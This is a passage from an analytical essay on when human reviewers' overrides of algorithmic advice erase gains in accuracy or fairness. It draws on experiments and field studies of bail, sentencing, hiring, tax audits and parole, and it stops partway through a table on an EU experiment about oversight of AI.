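An algorithm's reputation also depends on the mistakes people have seen it make. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) studied whether people are more willing to take advice from a machine whose mistakes resemble their own. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, whether people in photographs were over 21, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again.

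The study had 901 participants. The researchers first had 305 of them judge 50 cases from one of the three tasks to learn which cases people found hard. They then built artificial decision aids by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. One type of aid was wrong only on the cases people most often got wrong, another only on the cases people most often got right, and a third at random. Within each task, the researchers compared equally accurate aids, so the aids differed only in which cases they got wrong.

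The other 596 participants answered each case, saw the aid's answer and then gave a final one. For the first 25 cases, they learned after each answer whether they and the aid had been right, so they could see what kinds of mistakes the aid made. For the next 25, they got no feedback, but gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

The table is calculated from the published results for all 50 cases.

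| | Aid with human-like mistakes | Aid with random mistakes | Aid with unlike-human mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the aid contradicted the person's first answer | 25.6% | 44.3% | 56.8% |
| Share of these in which the person switched to the aid's answer | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Cases where the person switched, out of all cases | 11.1% | 13.7% | 15.0% |

People were much more willing to change their minds when they were advised by an aid that made human-like mistakes than by one whose mistakes were unlike a person's. They also rated it as more useful, predictable and accurate, although the two aids were equally accurate. But the human-like aid seldom contradicted people, because its answers mostly matched theirs. The other aid contradicted them more than twice as often, so it changed more answers overall despite being less persuasive each time.

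This is a problem for complementarity, in which a human and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. Complementarity requires the algorithm to be right where people are wrong. But if two algorithms are equally accurate, the one that is right on more of the cases people find hard must make more mistakes on the easy ones. People notice those mistakes, which gives them a reason to doubt the algorithm that could help them more.

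Based on the regression that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report, when the aid with unlike-human mistakes correctly contradicted a wrong answer, people switched an estimated 36% of the time, compared with about 47% for the aid with human-like mistakes. People also accepted less of its bad advice, about 12% compared with 34% for the other aid, as one would expect if its mistakes were on cases people found easy.

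Overall, people's final answers were slightly more accurate with the aid whose mistakes were unlike their own, but the difference was only just statistically significant. With that aid, people also fell further short of the accuracy they could have reached by always choosing correctly. A developer who picked the more popular aid would have picked the slightly less helpful one.

The aids' reputations may not explain all of the difference in persuasion. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made the aids as accurate as a majority vote of the earlier participants. The aid with human-like mistakes then always gave the majority's answer, so it contradicted only people who disagreed with the majority. Those people may have been unsure already, while the other aid contradicted many people on cases they found easy. The aids were also more extreme than most real algorithms would be, and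 the participants were members of the public rather than professionals.

### Other reasons for rejecting correct advice

People can reject a correct output for reasons unrelated to its unfamiliarity. Four explanations can account for the same override, but they differ in what triggers it and whether people are likely to stop overriding.

| Explanation | What triggers the rejection | Would it matter that the advice came from an algorithm? | Would experience reduce it? |
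|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | The advice conflicts with what the person has learned about such cases | No | Yes, if the person tries the advice and it works |
| Aversion after an error | The person has seen the algorithm make a mistake | Yes, a human adviser would keep more of the person's confidence | Not necessarily, since experience reveals more errors |
| Preference for confirmation | The advice differs from the person's own view of the case | No | Only if the person's views change |
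| Biased learning | The person has seen too few results of advice she rejected | No | No, if rejecting advice prevents its results from being seen |

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its record warrants. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who made the term well known, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

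Distrust of algorithms cannot explain what happened in the kitchen game, because players did not know that an algorithm had produced the tip. In a small pilot study, Bastani and colleagues told players the source and found no significant difference in compliance. Aversion to errors in general also cannot explain the results of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, because participants saw only machines, and the machines they compared made equally many mistakes. Participants seem to have minded the kind of mistake. The two ideas are compatible, though, since people may lose confidence in algorithms partly because some of their errors look absurd.

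It is harder to tell whether people reject advice because it is unfamiliar or because it doesn't confirm what they already think. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system about where to go. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and adding explanations did not increase their trust. If officers accept only the advice they already agree with, the system cannot correct their mistakes.

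An output can be strange, contradict a person's own judgment, or both. A risk score of 30% contradicts a judge who estimated 15%, but it isn't strange. A radiologist may find it strange that a network predicts knee pain from features nobody can identify, while having no view about how much pain the patient is in. The correct kitchen tip was both strange and contrary to players' own plans, so the experiment cannot show which of the two led them to reject it. An experiment that varied strangeness and contradiction separately would help, because training might make people familiar with a kind of output without making them more willing to accept outputs that contradict them.

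### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that most studies have found the opposite, and that results vary with the task.

Part of the conflict may come from whether people have seen the algorithm perform. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had, while people who know only that advice comes from an algorithm have seen no errors to hold against it. If so, a hospital's doctors might be enthusiastic about a new system and then override it too often after its first conspicuous mistake.

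Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation of algorithms was weaker in two situations that are common where people can override them: when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between an algorithm's and another person's, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. A judge or a doctor is usually in both situations, so the enthusiasm of online volunteers is a poor guide to how often professionals will accept a correct output.

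Accepting more advice isn't always an improvement either. When Shi and colleagues' panels could see a model's suggestions, they did worse on the questions the model got wrong, and people who readily follow an algorithm also follow its biased advice. People can reject too many correct outputs and accept too many wrong ones in the same job.

### Why mistaken distrust can last

In the kitchen, more people followed the correct tip as they gained experience. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, explain why this may not happen at work. In their mathematical model, a person supervises a machine and revises her opinion of it when she learns whether its recommendations were right. But she learns this only when she decides to act, for example by ordering a biopsy.

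Suppose a system recommends biopsies for 50 patients whom a doctor considers healthy, and 35 of them have cancer. If she orders the biopsies, she will learn that the system was right and she was wrong about 70% of these patients. If she cancels all 50, she will have no results, at least until some of the patients become ill, and so no reason to trust the next such recommendation any more than she trusted these.

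This is the selective labels problem again, but here it affects what the reviewer learns about the algorithm. The results she sees can also make the algorithm look worse than it is. If she orders a biopsy it advised against, she will discover any cancer it missed, but if she cancels a biopsy it recommended, she won't see any cancer it would have caught.

The kitchen players who ignored the tip also learned nothing directly about it, but they risked little more than a bonus by trying it later. A doctor who doubts a recommendation cannot order a biopsy on a healthy-looking patient just to test the system. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the doctor tries to make the best choice for each patient. Under some conditions, she keeps overruling a better machine indefinitely and never finds out whether it is better. Under others, she can become convinced that a machine is better than she is when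 it is not.

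## When do overrides erase the gain in accuracy?

A reviewer who rejects some correct outputs can still improve an algorithm's decisions if she catches enough wrong ones. The number she has to catch depends on the algorithm's accuracy, and catching enough of them gets harder as the algorithm improves.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an algorithm gives yes-or-no answers and is right with probability *A*. A reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. With only two possible answers, every override of a wrong answer corrects it and every override of a right answer spoils it, so

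change in accuracy = *h*(1 − *A*) − *fA*.

The overrides help only if this is greater than zero, which means

*h* / *f* > *A* / (1 − *A*).

The left side is how many times as likely the reviewer is to override a wrong answer as a right one. The right side is the odds that the algorithm is right. If the algorithm is right 70% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% accuracy the threshold is 9, at 95% it is 19, and at 99% it is 99. In each case more than half of her overrides must be right, as with the odd answers.

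A better algorithm can turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one. Suppose a reviewer overrides 30% of an algorithm's wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. If the algorithm is 90% accurate, she corrects 30 of every 1,000 cases and spoils 27, a small improvement. If a new algorithm is 95% accurate and she reviews in the same way, she corrects only 15 cases, because there are fewer mistakes to find, and spoils 28 or 29.

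If the two kinds of mistake differ in harm, the right side has to be multiplied by the harm of a wrong override divided by the harm of the error a right override corrects. *A* also becomes the accuracy of the kind of answer she is overriding. Suppose that 90% of an algorithm's "healthy" results are right, and that a missed disease is three times as harmful as a needless follow-up. A doctor who overrides "healthy" results then only has to be three times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one. If a missed disease were more than nine times as harmful, even random overrides would reduce the total harm, and the hospital should move the algorithm's threshold instead.

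### How the whole gain disappears

Overrides that fall short of break-even make decisions less accurate than the algorithm's own, but the decisions may still be more accurate than what people would decide without it. Overrides erase the whole gain only when the reviewer and the algorithm together are no more accurate than a person working alone.

Suppose the algorithm is 90% accurate, an unaided person is 80% accurate, and the reviewer overrides 30% of the algorithm's wrong answers. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases as she overrides more of its right answers.

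| Share of right answers overridden | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 93.0% |
| 2% | 30 | 18 | 91.2% |
| 3.3% | 30 | 30 | 90.0% |
| 5% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 84.0% |
| 14.4% | 30 | 130 | 80.0% |
| 20% | 30 | 180 | 75.0% |

Overrides stop improving accuracy once the reviewer rejects 3.3% of the algorithm's correct answers, and they erase the whole gain at about 14%. At that rate the reviewer still accepts six of every seven correct answers, so few people would consider the reviewer stubborn.

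The override rate alone is a poor guide to a reviewer's accuracy. At 14.4%, she overrides 160 cases in all and has an accuracy of 80%. Another reviewer could also override 160 cases but reach 93% by correcting 95 errors and introducing 65 new ones.

A reviewer who follows her own judgment whenever she disagrees with the algorithm will be exactly as accurate as she would be without it. If she is right 80% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's, she will disagree with it in 260 of the 1,000 cases and be right in only 80 of them. A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm can still improve on it, but only if she defers to it in most disagreements and overrides it where she is usually right. For example, if she overrides it only in 40 cases where she has solid private information, and is right in 32, accuracy rises from 90% to 92.4%.

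### Sixty-two bail judges

The most detailed evidence on whether real reviewers manage this comes from Angelova and colleagues, who studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges, then converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest.

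Judges see the algorithm's recommendation in a report that also contains facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer noted. They usually decide from this report, before a video hearing that tends to last less than five minutes. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants recommended for release and releasing 54% of those recommended for detention.

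The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because counting right and wrong recommendations would have been misleading. The study's estimates imply that only about a fifth of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Most of those recommendations were therefore "wrong", but a court that puts enough weight on misconduct might still want to follow them.

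That comparison runs into the selective labels problem, but the court assigned judges by shift, so defendants arrested at about the same time came before different judges more or less at random. The method has three steps:

- Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score. Each judge saw a similar mix of them, but some judges released nearly all and others released far fewer.
- Plot each judge's misconduct rate against his or her release rate, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line then gives the misconduct rate the court would have seen if it had released everyone in the group.
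- Repeat this for other risk scores, until there is an estimate for the algorithm at every release rate the judges actually chose.

For all defendants together, the line reaches 14.7% at full release, while a more flexible curve gives 13.5%. But the main result changes little under other assumptions. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the same kind of assumption would have allowed any figure from 0% to 98%.

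In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. These results come from a 2023 working paper. The 90% and 10% figures are the same in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

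The judges seem to have done worse than a lottery would have, detaining people who were safer on average than those they released. Of every 100 defendants, they released 83, and about 13 of those committed misconduct (15.9%). If the court had released all 100, about 15 would have committed misconduct (14.7%). The 17 they detained would therefore have added fewer than two cases, a rate of about 9%. The size of the gap is uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move the 9% by about six points.

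Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' own release rates would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year, worth $2.8 million. Alternatively, the city could release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and still have a lower rate of misconduct among those released. Those additional people would keep earnings and benefits worth an estimated $58 million. The $2.8 million figure uses the lowest available estimates of what crimes cost, but the contrast suggests that the judges' needless detentions were more expensive than their mistaken releases.

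The city's algorithm was simple, but a machine-learning model trained on the same inputs lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than that model. The study shows that overrides made decisions less accurate than the algorithm's. It does not show whether they erased everything the city gained by introducing the algorithm, because it did not measure how these judges would have decided without one.

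### What the better judges did differently

High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm equally often, at similar risk scores. The researchers classed judges as low-skill if they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and everyone else as high-skill. The high-skill group is larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, but on average its members lowered misconduct by 1.5 points, while low-skill judges raised it by 3.5. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group. No other characteristic distinguished the groups, including years of experience, sex, race, party and a background as a prosecutor.

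The two groups also read the recorded facts in much the same way. For each group, the researchers simulated a court that followed the judges' predicted decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The two simulated courts had nearly identical misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. The real high-skill judges did better than their simulated court and the real low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so private information helped the first group and hurt the second. In New York, such information hurt on average, but a minority of judges there may have used it well.

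Several differences between high-skill and low-skill judges suggest how this happened. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people when the pretrial officer's notes listed aggravating factors, which were a good predictor of misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, those with high skill attached more importance to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less to demographic facts such as race.

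Low-skill judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the deepest drop, about 12 points, two shifts after the event. High-skill judges did not react measurably. Across all judges, misconduct among the people released hardly changed after such an event, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved nothing.

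Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from helping defendants rather than predicting their behaviour. At the same risk score, high-skill judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, while low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to demand money. If supervision and treatment keep people out of trouble, there will be less misconduct among the defendants of a judge who orders them than under the algorithm, even if she is no better at ranking defendants by risk. That would still be a good reason to keep her, but a different one from the broken-leg case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks.

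This skill seems to last. Judges who did better against the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do better in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers adjusted for statistical noise. But even with an average of hundreds of cases per judge, most judges' results were too imprecise to say with confidence who belonged to the 10%.

### Hiring, retail and inspections

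Managers who hire workers seem to make the same kind of mistake. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had begun using an online test to recruit for a routine service job. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The firms' main problem was turnover. The median worker stayed 99 days, and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

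After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. But managers often made exceptions by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, or a red one when a yellow or green one was. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who worked at the same location and had similar applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time.

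The researchers also compared locations, which gives a rough estimate of how high the exception rate must be to erase the gain. At a location with an average exception rate, the test lengthened stays by 0.23 log points, or about 26%. That gain shrank by 0.14 log points for each standard deviation above the average rate. If the relationship is linear, the gain disappeared at about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so exceptions erased only part of it at most locations.

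This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because nobody assigned managers a rate of exceptions. The firms' records also omit job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as though she had ignored the test. The best answer to these problems comes from applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference too small to be sure of. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something useful that the test missed, the people hired first should have stayed longer.

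Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, compared decisions at a car-parts retailer when merchants could and could not overrule a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profit on average. Overrides did better for products whose sales were still growing, where a tool that learns from past sales has less data.

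In a pilot for restaurant inspections, overrides seem to have erased the whole gain. *Decision Authority and Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the pilot, in which an inspections department tried two algorithms, one much simpler than the other, for deciding where to send inspectors. Both predicted substantially better than the department's existing practice. But the inspectors could choose which recommendations to follow, and their decisions did not improve.

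### Where officials' own choices held up

Tax audits in Senegal are the clearest case of people choosing better than an algorithm. The tax authority let inspectors choose half of a year's audits and used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors' did, cost more relative to the evasion they detected, and did not reduce corruption.

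The size of the inspectors' advantage is much less certain than its direction. One listing of the same paper gives 47% instead of 89%. *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, reported that both methods uncovered equivalent rates of evasion, and that the inspectors' audits led to more in fines because they chose larger firms. The abstract of a talk by Brockmeyer also said that the amounts of evasion were similar, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. No version reports that the algorithm found more evasion than the inspectors did.

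The 2021 account suggests one reason why. If two firms each hide a fifth of what they owe, auditing the one that owes ten times as much will bring in ten times the money. An algorithm that scores firms by how likely they are to cheat, and gives too little weight to the sums involved, will waste audits on small firms. An inspector who corrects for this is making up for a badly chosen target. A doctor would be doing the same by overriding the health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness.

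Inspectors could also quietly override the algorithm by not carrying out the audits it selected. They were 17 or 18 percentage points less likely to conduct these audits, depending on the version, and Brockmeyer reports that recorded differences between the firms do not explain this. Part of the shortfall in detected evasion may therefore be due to audits that never took place. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when an agency gives inspectors an algorithm's list, but weaker evidence of what they would have found by auditing every firm on it.

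In the same country, bureaucrats performed worse than an algorithm in property taxation. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared the two in *Discretion versus algorithms*, as part of Senegal's first digital property tax census, and attribute the gap to the bureaucrats' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. A tax inspector may know much about the large firms in his district, while few officials know what thousands of private houses are worth. This difference in knowledge could explain why discretion did well in one case and badly in the other, though neither experiment tested it directly.

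Overrides by parole officers in Georgia also seem to help, but the result is harder to interpret. The state's algorithm gives each person leaving prison a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people with scores close to the line between two levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 15% of them and lighter for 11%. Stricter overrides led to less reoffending, and lighter ones made no significant difference.

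Assamidanov and Powell see this as a sign that officers notice things the algorithm misses. But closer supervision may reduce reoffending for almost anyone. If it does, stricter overrides would look successful even if officers chose people at random. To show that officers notice something the algorithm misses, the study would have to find that extra supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same score. The lighter overrides are more promising, since they saved officers' time without a measurable rise in reoffending. Bail studies largely avoid this problem because they compare misconduct only among people who were free.

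### When reviewers have other aims

An override that looks like a mistake may serve a goal that the algorithm doesn't take into account. A manager might hire a fast worker even though that person will soon quit, and a judge might release a risky defendant because the defendant has a child at home. The table shows how far the field studies account for such goals.

| | Outcome measured | Another possible aim | How the study deals with it |
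|---|---|---|---|
| Bail (Angelova and colleagues) | Missed court dates and new arrests | Preventing the worst crimes; treating racial groups equally | The law allows judges to consider only misconduct; the researchers also repeated the analysis with other outcomes |
| Hiring (Hoffman and colleagues) | How long workers stay | Hiring faster workers | Compared output per hour for about a quarter of the workers |
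| Retail (Kesavan and Kushwaha) | Profit | Commercial goals beyond the experiment, such as customer loyalty | Profit combines many commercial aims, but not later ones |
| Inspections (Kim and colleagues) | The department's inspection results | Other goals of the department | Found that inspectors did pursue such goals, without improving outcomes |
| Tax audits (Bachas and colleagues) | Evasion detected | Saving staff time; taking bribes | Examined costs and corruption as well |
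| Parole (Assamidanov and Powell) | New arrests within three years | Preventing violence in particular | Does not test it |

The bail study has the strongest answer to the objection that judges may be pursuing goals other than accuracy. If low-skill judges were concentrating on serious crime, they should have looked better when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, but 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar for missed court dates alone and for violent crime alone. If the judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness, the less accurate ones should have been fairer, but they were less fair. Some judges may have had aims the law forbids, such as sparing people with families. Angelova and colleagues accept that such a judge might predict well, but she would still be failing at the job the law gives her.

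In hiring, exceptions did not produce faster workers. The estimates were imprecise, but they rule out all but a tiny improvement in output per hour. Output per hour is a suitable measure for this job because people work alone at one task, and the managers who hired them did not later supervise them. It would be less convincing for surgeons or teachers, because no single number describes their work.

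The parole study shows how such an aim can go unnoticed. People whose officers supervised them more strictly than the algorithm recommended had fewer previous felony arrests than those whose officers followed it (5.1 against 5.6), but they had more arrests for violence (1.3 against 0.9) and had served longer sentences. Officers may have been trying to prevent violent crimes, and a count of all new arrests would reveal little about whether they succeeded.

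### What pooled experiments add

Experiments can avoid this objection, because the researchers set the goal and tell participants what it is. Researchers can also measure people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, which they can't do in most field studies. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is usually considered a small effect.

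The average combines two opposite results. Human-AI combinations did about 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI system, but about 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is roughly what the break-even condition predicts. People who are good at a task need less skill at choosing when to override, because the algorithm is wrong more often, and they probably have more of that skill too. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between options, as judges and recruiters do. Results were better for tasks that involved making something, such as text.

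The comparison sets a high standard, since an organisation does not always know in advance whether its staff or its algorithm is better. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers collected studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's language models existed. With stronger models, people would make the results worse on more tasks, unless they also became better at knowing when to defer to the algorithm.

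In a more recent synthesis, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most, that judges often override it, and that few studies show when overriding it helps. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and nearly all their evidence is American. In many of these courts, there may have been no gain for overrides to erase, because judges kept deciding much as they had before the algorithm was introduced.

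## When do overrides bring bias back?

Overrides can undo an algorithm's gains in fairness as well as in accuracy. Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 70% of the defendants in each of two groups, and judges override 10% of the release recommendations in group A and 25% in group B. Release rates become 63% in group A and 52.5% in group B, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. If the same judges would have produced a 12-point gap without the algorithm, their overrides have restored seven-eighths of it.

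The usual checks could miss this. An audit of the algorithm would find that it recommends release equally often for both groups. If the groups are the same size, the judges overrode 17.5% of all release recommendations, which sounds low. And if half the overrides in each group were right, they did not change accuracy.

Overrides in the other direction can widen the gap further. The algorithm recommends detention for the remaining 30% of each group. If judges release 30% of these people in group A and 10% in group B, release rates rise to 72% and 55.5%. This widens the gap to 16.5 points, which is larger than if the judges had decided alone.

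A gap that large also reveals something about its cause. Suppose judges followed the algorithm in the same random share of cases in both groups, and decided the rest as they would have without it. Then

final gap = share followed × algorithm's gap + (1 − share followed) × judges' own gap.

Unless judges follow the algorithm selectively, the resulting gap must lie between the algorithm's gap and the judges' own, here between 0 and 12 points.

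Unequal override rates do not prove prejudice, because judges may have private information that counts against one group more often. Testing this explanation requires data on outcomes as well as decisions. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who predicted less accurately were also less fair, which is evidence against the private information explanation.

### Money bail in Kentucky

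Kentucky's bail reform shows how people can apply the same recommendation unequally. From 2011 to 2013, the period researchers studied, a court officer described each new arrest to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points and a label of low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation to require no money from anyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had required no money in only 32%. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

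Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants at low or moderate risk, for whom the law recommended lenient bail, with high-risk defendants, for whom it made no recommendation. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate was 10 points higher for white defendants.

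If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, and required money from everyone at high risk, the gap across all defendants would have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' departures from the recommendation account for almost two-thirds of it. Before the law, the gap was only about 1.4 points. Following the recommendation even-handedly would therefore not have produced a gap anywhere near 9.3 points. Kentucky's judges created a new disparity more than they restored an old one, by accepting the advice more often in some cases than in others.

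Black defendants still gained from the law. People who care mainly about how many defendants have to pay for their release could call it a success for both groups, but those who care about equal treatment at equal risk could call it a failure.

The unequal response could have come from judges who treated their own Black and white defendants differently, or from differences between courts. Suppose a rural judge receives lenient recommendations for 900 white and 100 Black defendants and follows 80% of them in each group. A city judge receives lenient recommendations for 500 white and 500 Black defendants and follows 40% in each group. Neither judge favours a group, but across the two courts 66% of the white defendants and 47% of the Black defendants receive lenient bail.

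Most of the Kentucky difference seems to have arisen in this second way. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges' responses to the recommendation were about 4 points weaker for every additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of their caseload. In an earlier study of the same law, Megan Stevenson also found that racial disparities did not change once she allowed for differences between courts. But in an interview with The Intercept (2020), she said judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. That may have happened in some courtrooms, but Albright's analysis suggests it explains little of the statewide gap.

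Differences between courts may still reflect racial bias. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges political cover, because they can point to the legislature if someone they release commits a crime, and that judges may expect less cover in racially mixed counties. The data cannot establish this. The link between a judge's caseload and response stayed the same size when Albright accounted for factors such as crime rates, elections and judges' experience, but it lost statistical significance when the analysis included whether the county was rural. The effects of race and city life are hard to separate because most counties in the state have very few Black defendants.

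The comparison also has only about three months of data from before the law, and Albright (2025), a later version of the paper, leaves the racial analysis out of its main text. The evidence that judges responded to the recommendation is therefore stronger than the evidence about race. The response also faded, and according to The Intercept, more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016.

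### Sentencing in Virginia

In Virginia, the algorithm offered no gain in fairness for overrides to erase. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as fraud and drug offences. It recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores, but judges followed this recommendation in fewer than half of these cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths.

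Racial disparities grew in the courts where the low-risk label influenced judges most. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

The Online Appendix (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) indicates the size of this second effect. Among defendants with the same risk score, the same recommended sentence under Virginia's guidelines and the same judge, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer. The difference hardly changed when the researchers also accounted for their own more detailed risk score, which used race as an input. This makes it less likely that judges had noticed a real difference in risk that the official score missed. Because the disparity appears among cases before the same judge, Virginia also differs from Kentucky, where most of the disparity came from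 differences between judges.

In the researchers' simulations, following the algorithm strictly slightly increased racial disparities, though the result was not robust. The effect on defendants under 23 was much clearer. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, so the algorithm gave young people high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15 points.

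The judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants and disadvantaged Black defendants. In both cases, judges treated people with the same risk score differently, and a statistical test cannot show which disparity is unjust. Many people would accept leniency towards a 19-year-old who is less culpable than an older offender, but few would defend a longer sentence because a defendant is Black. A court that banned overrides to prevent these longer sentences would also prevent leniency towards young defendants.

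It would have gained little accuracy in return. The score's AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, and the researchers' own model reached only 0.591 even with many more inputs. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration rates.

Another Virginia study, covering more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, found more favourable results for jail time. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that judges who used the score imposed markedly less jail time but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

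Defendants with the same score in court records may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* avoids that problem by using invented cases. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan randomly gave 340 judges one of four versions of a case, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively rich or poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the richer defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poorer one. Judges may decide differently in court than on paper, but in this experiment the defendant's class alone changed how they used the same information.

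### Recruiters and bankers with a fair AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, partly to protect people from discrimination. In an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's research centre tested whether oversight provides this protection (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

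The researchers had 528 members of the public add numbers under a time limit and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to "hire" or "lend to", knowing their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed. The professionals could see each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score.

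The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first had no AI. The second saw grades from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality, and the third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

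| | Number of professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
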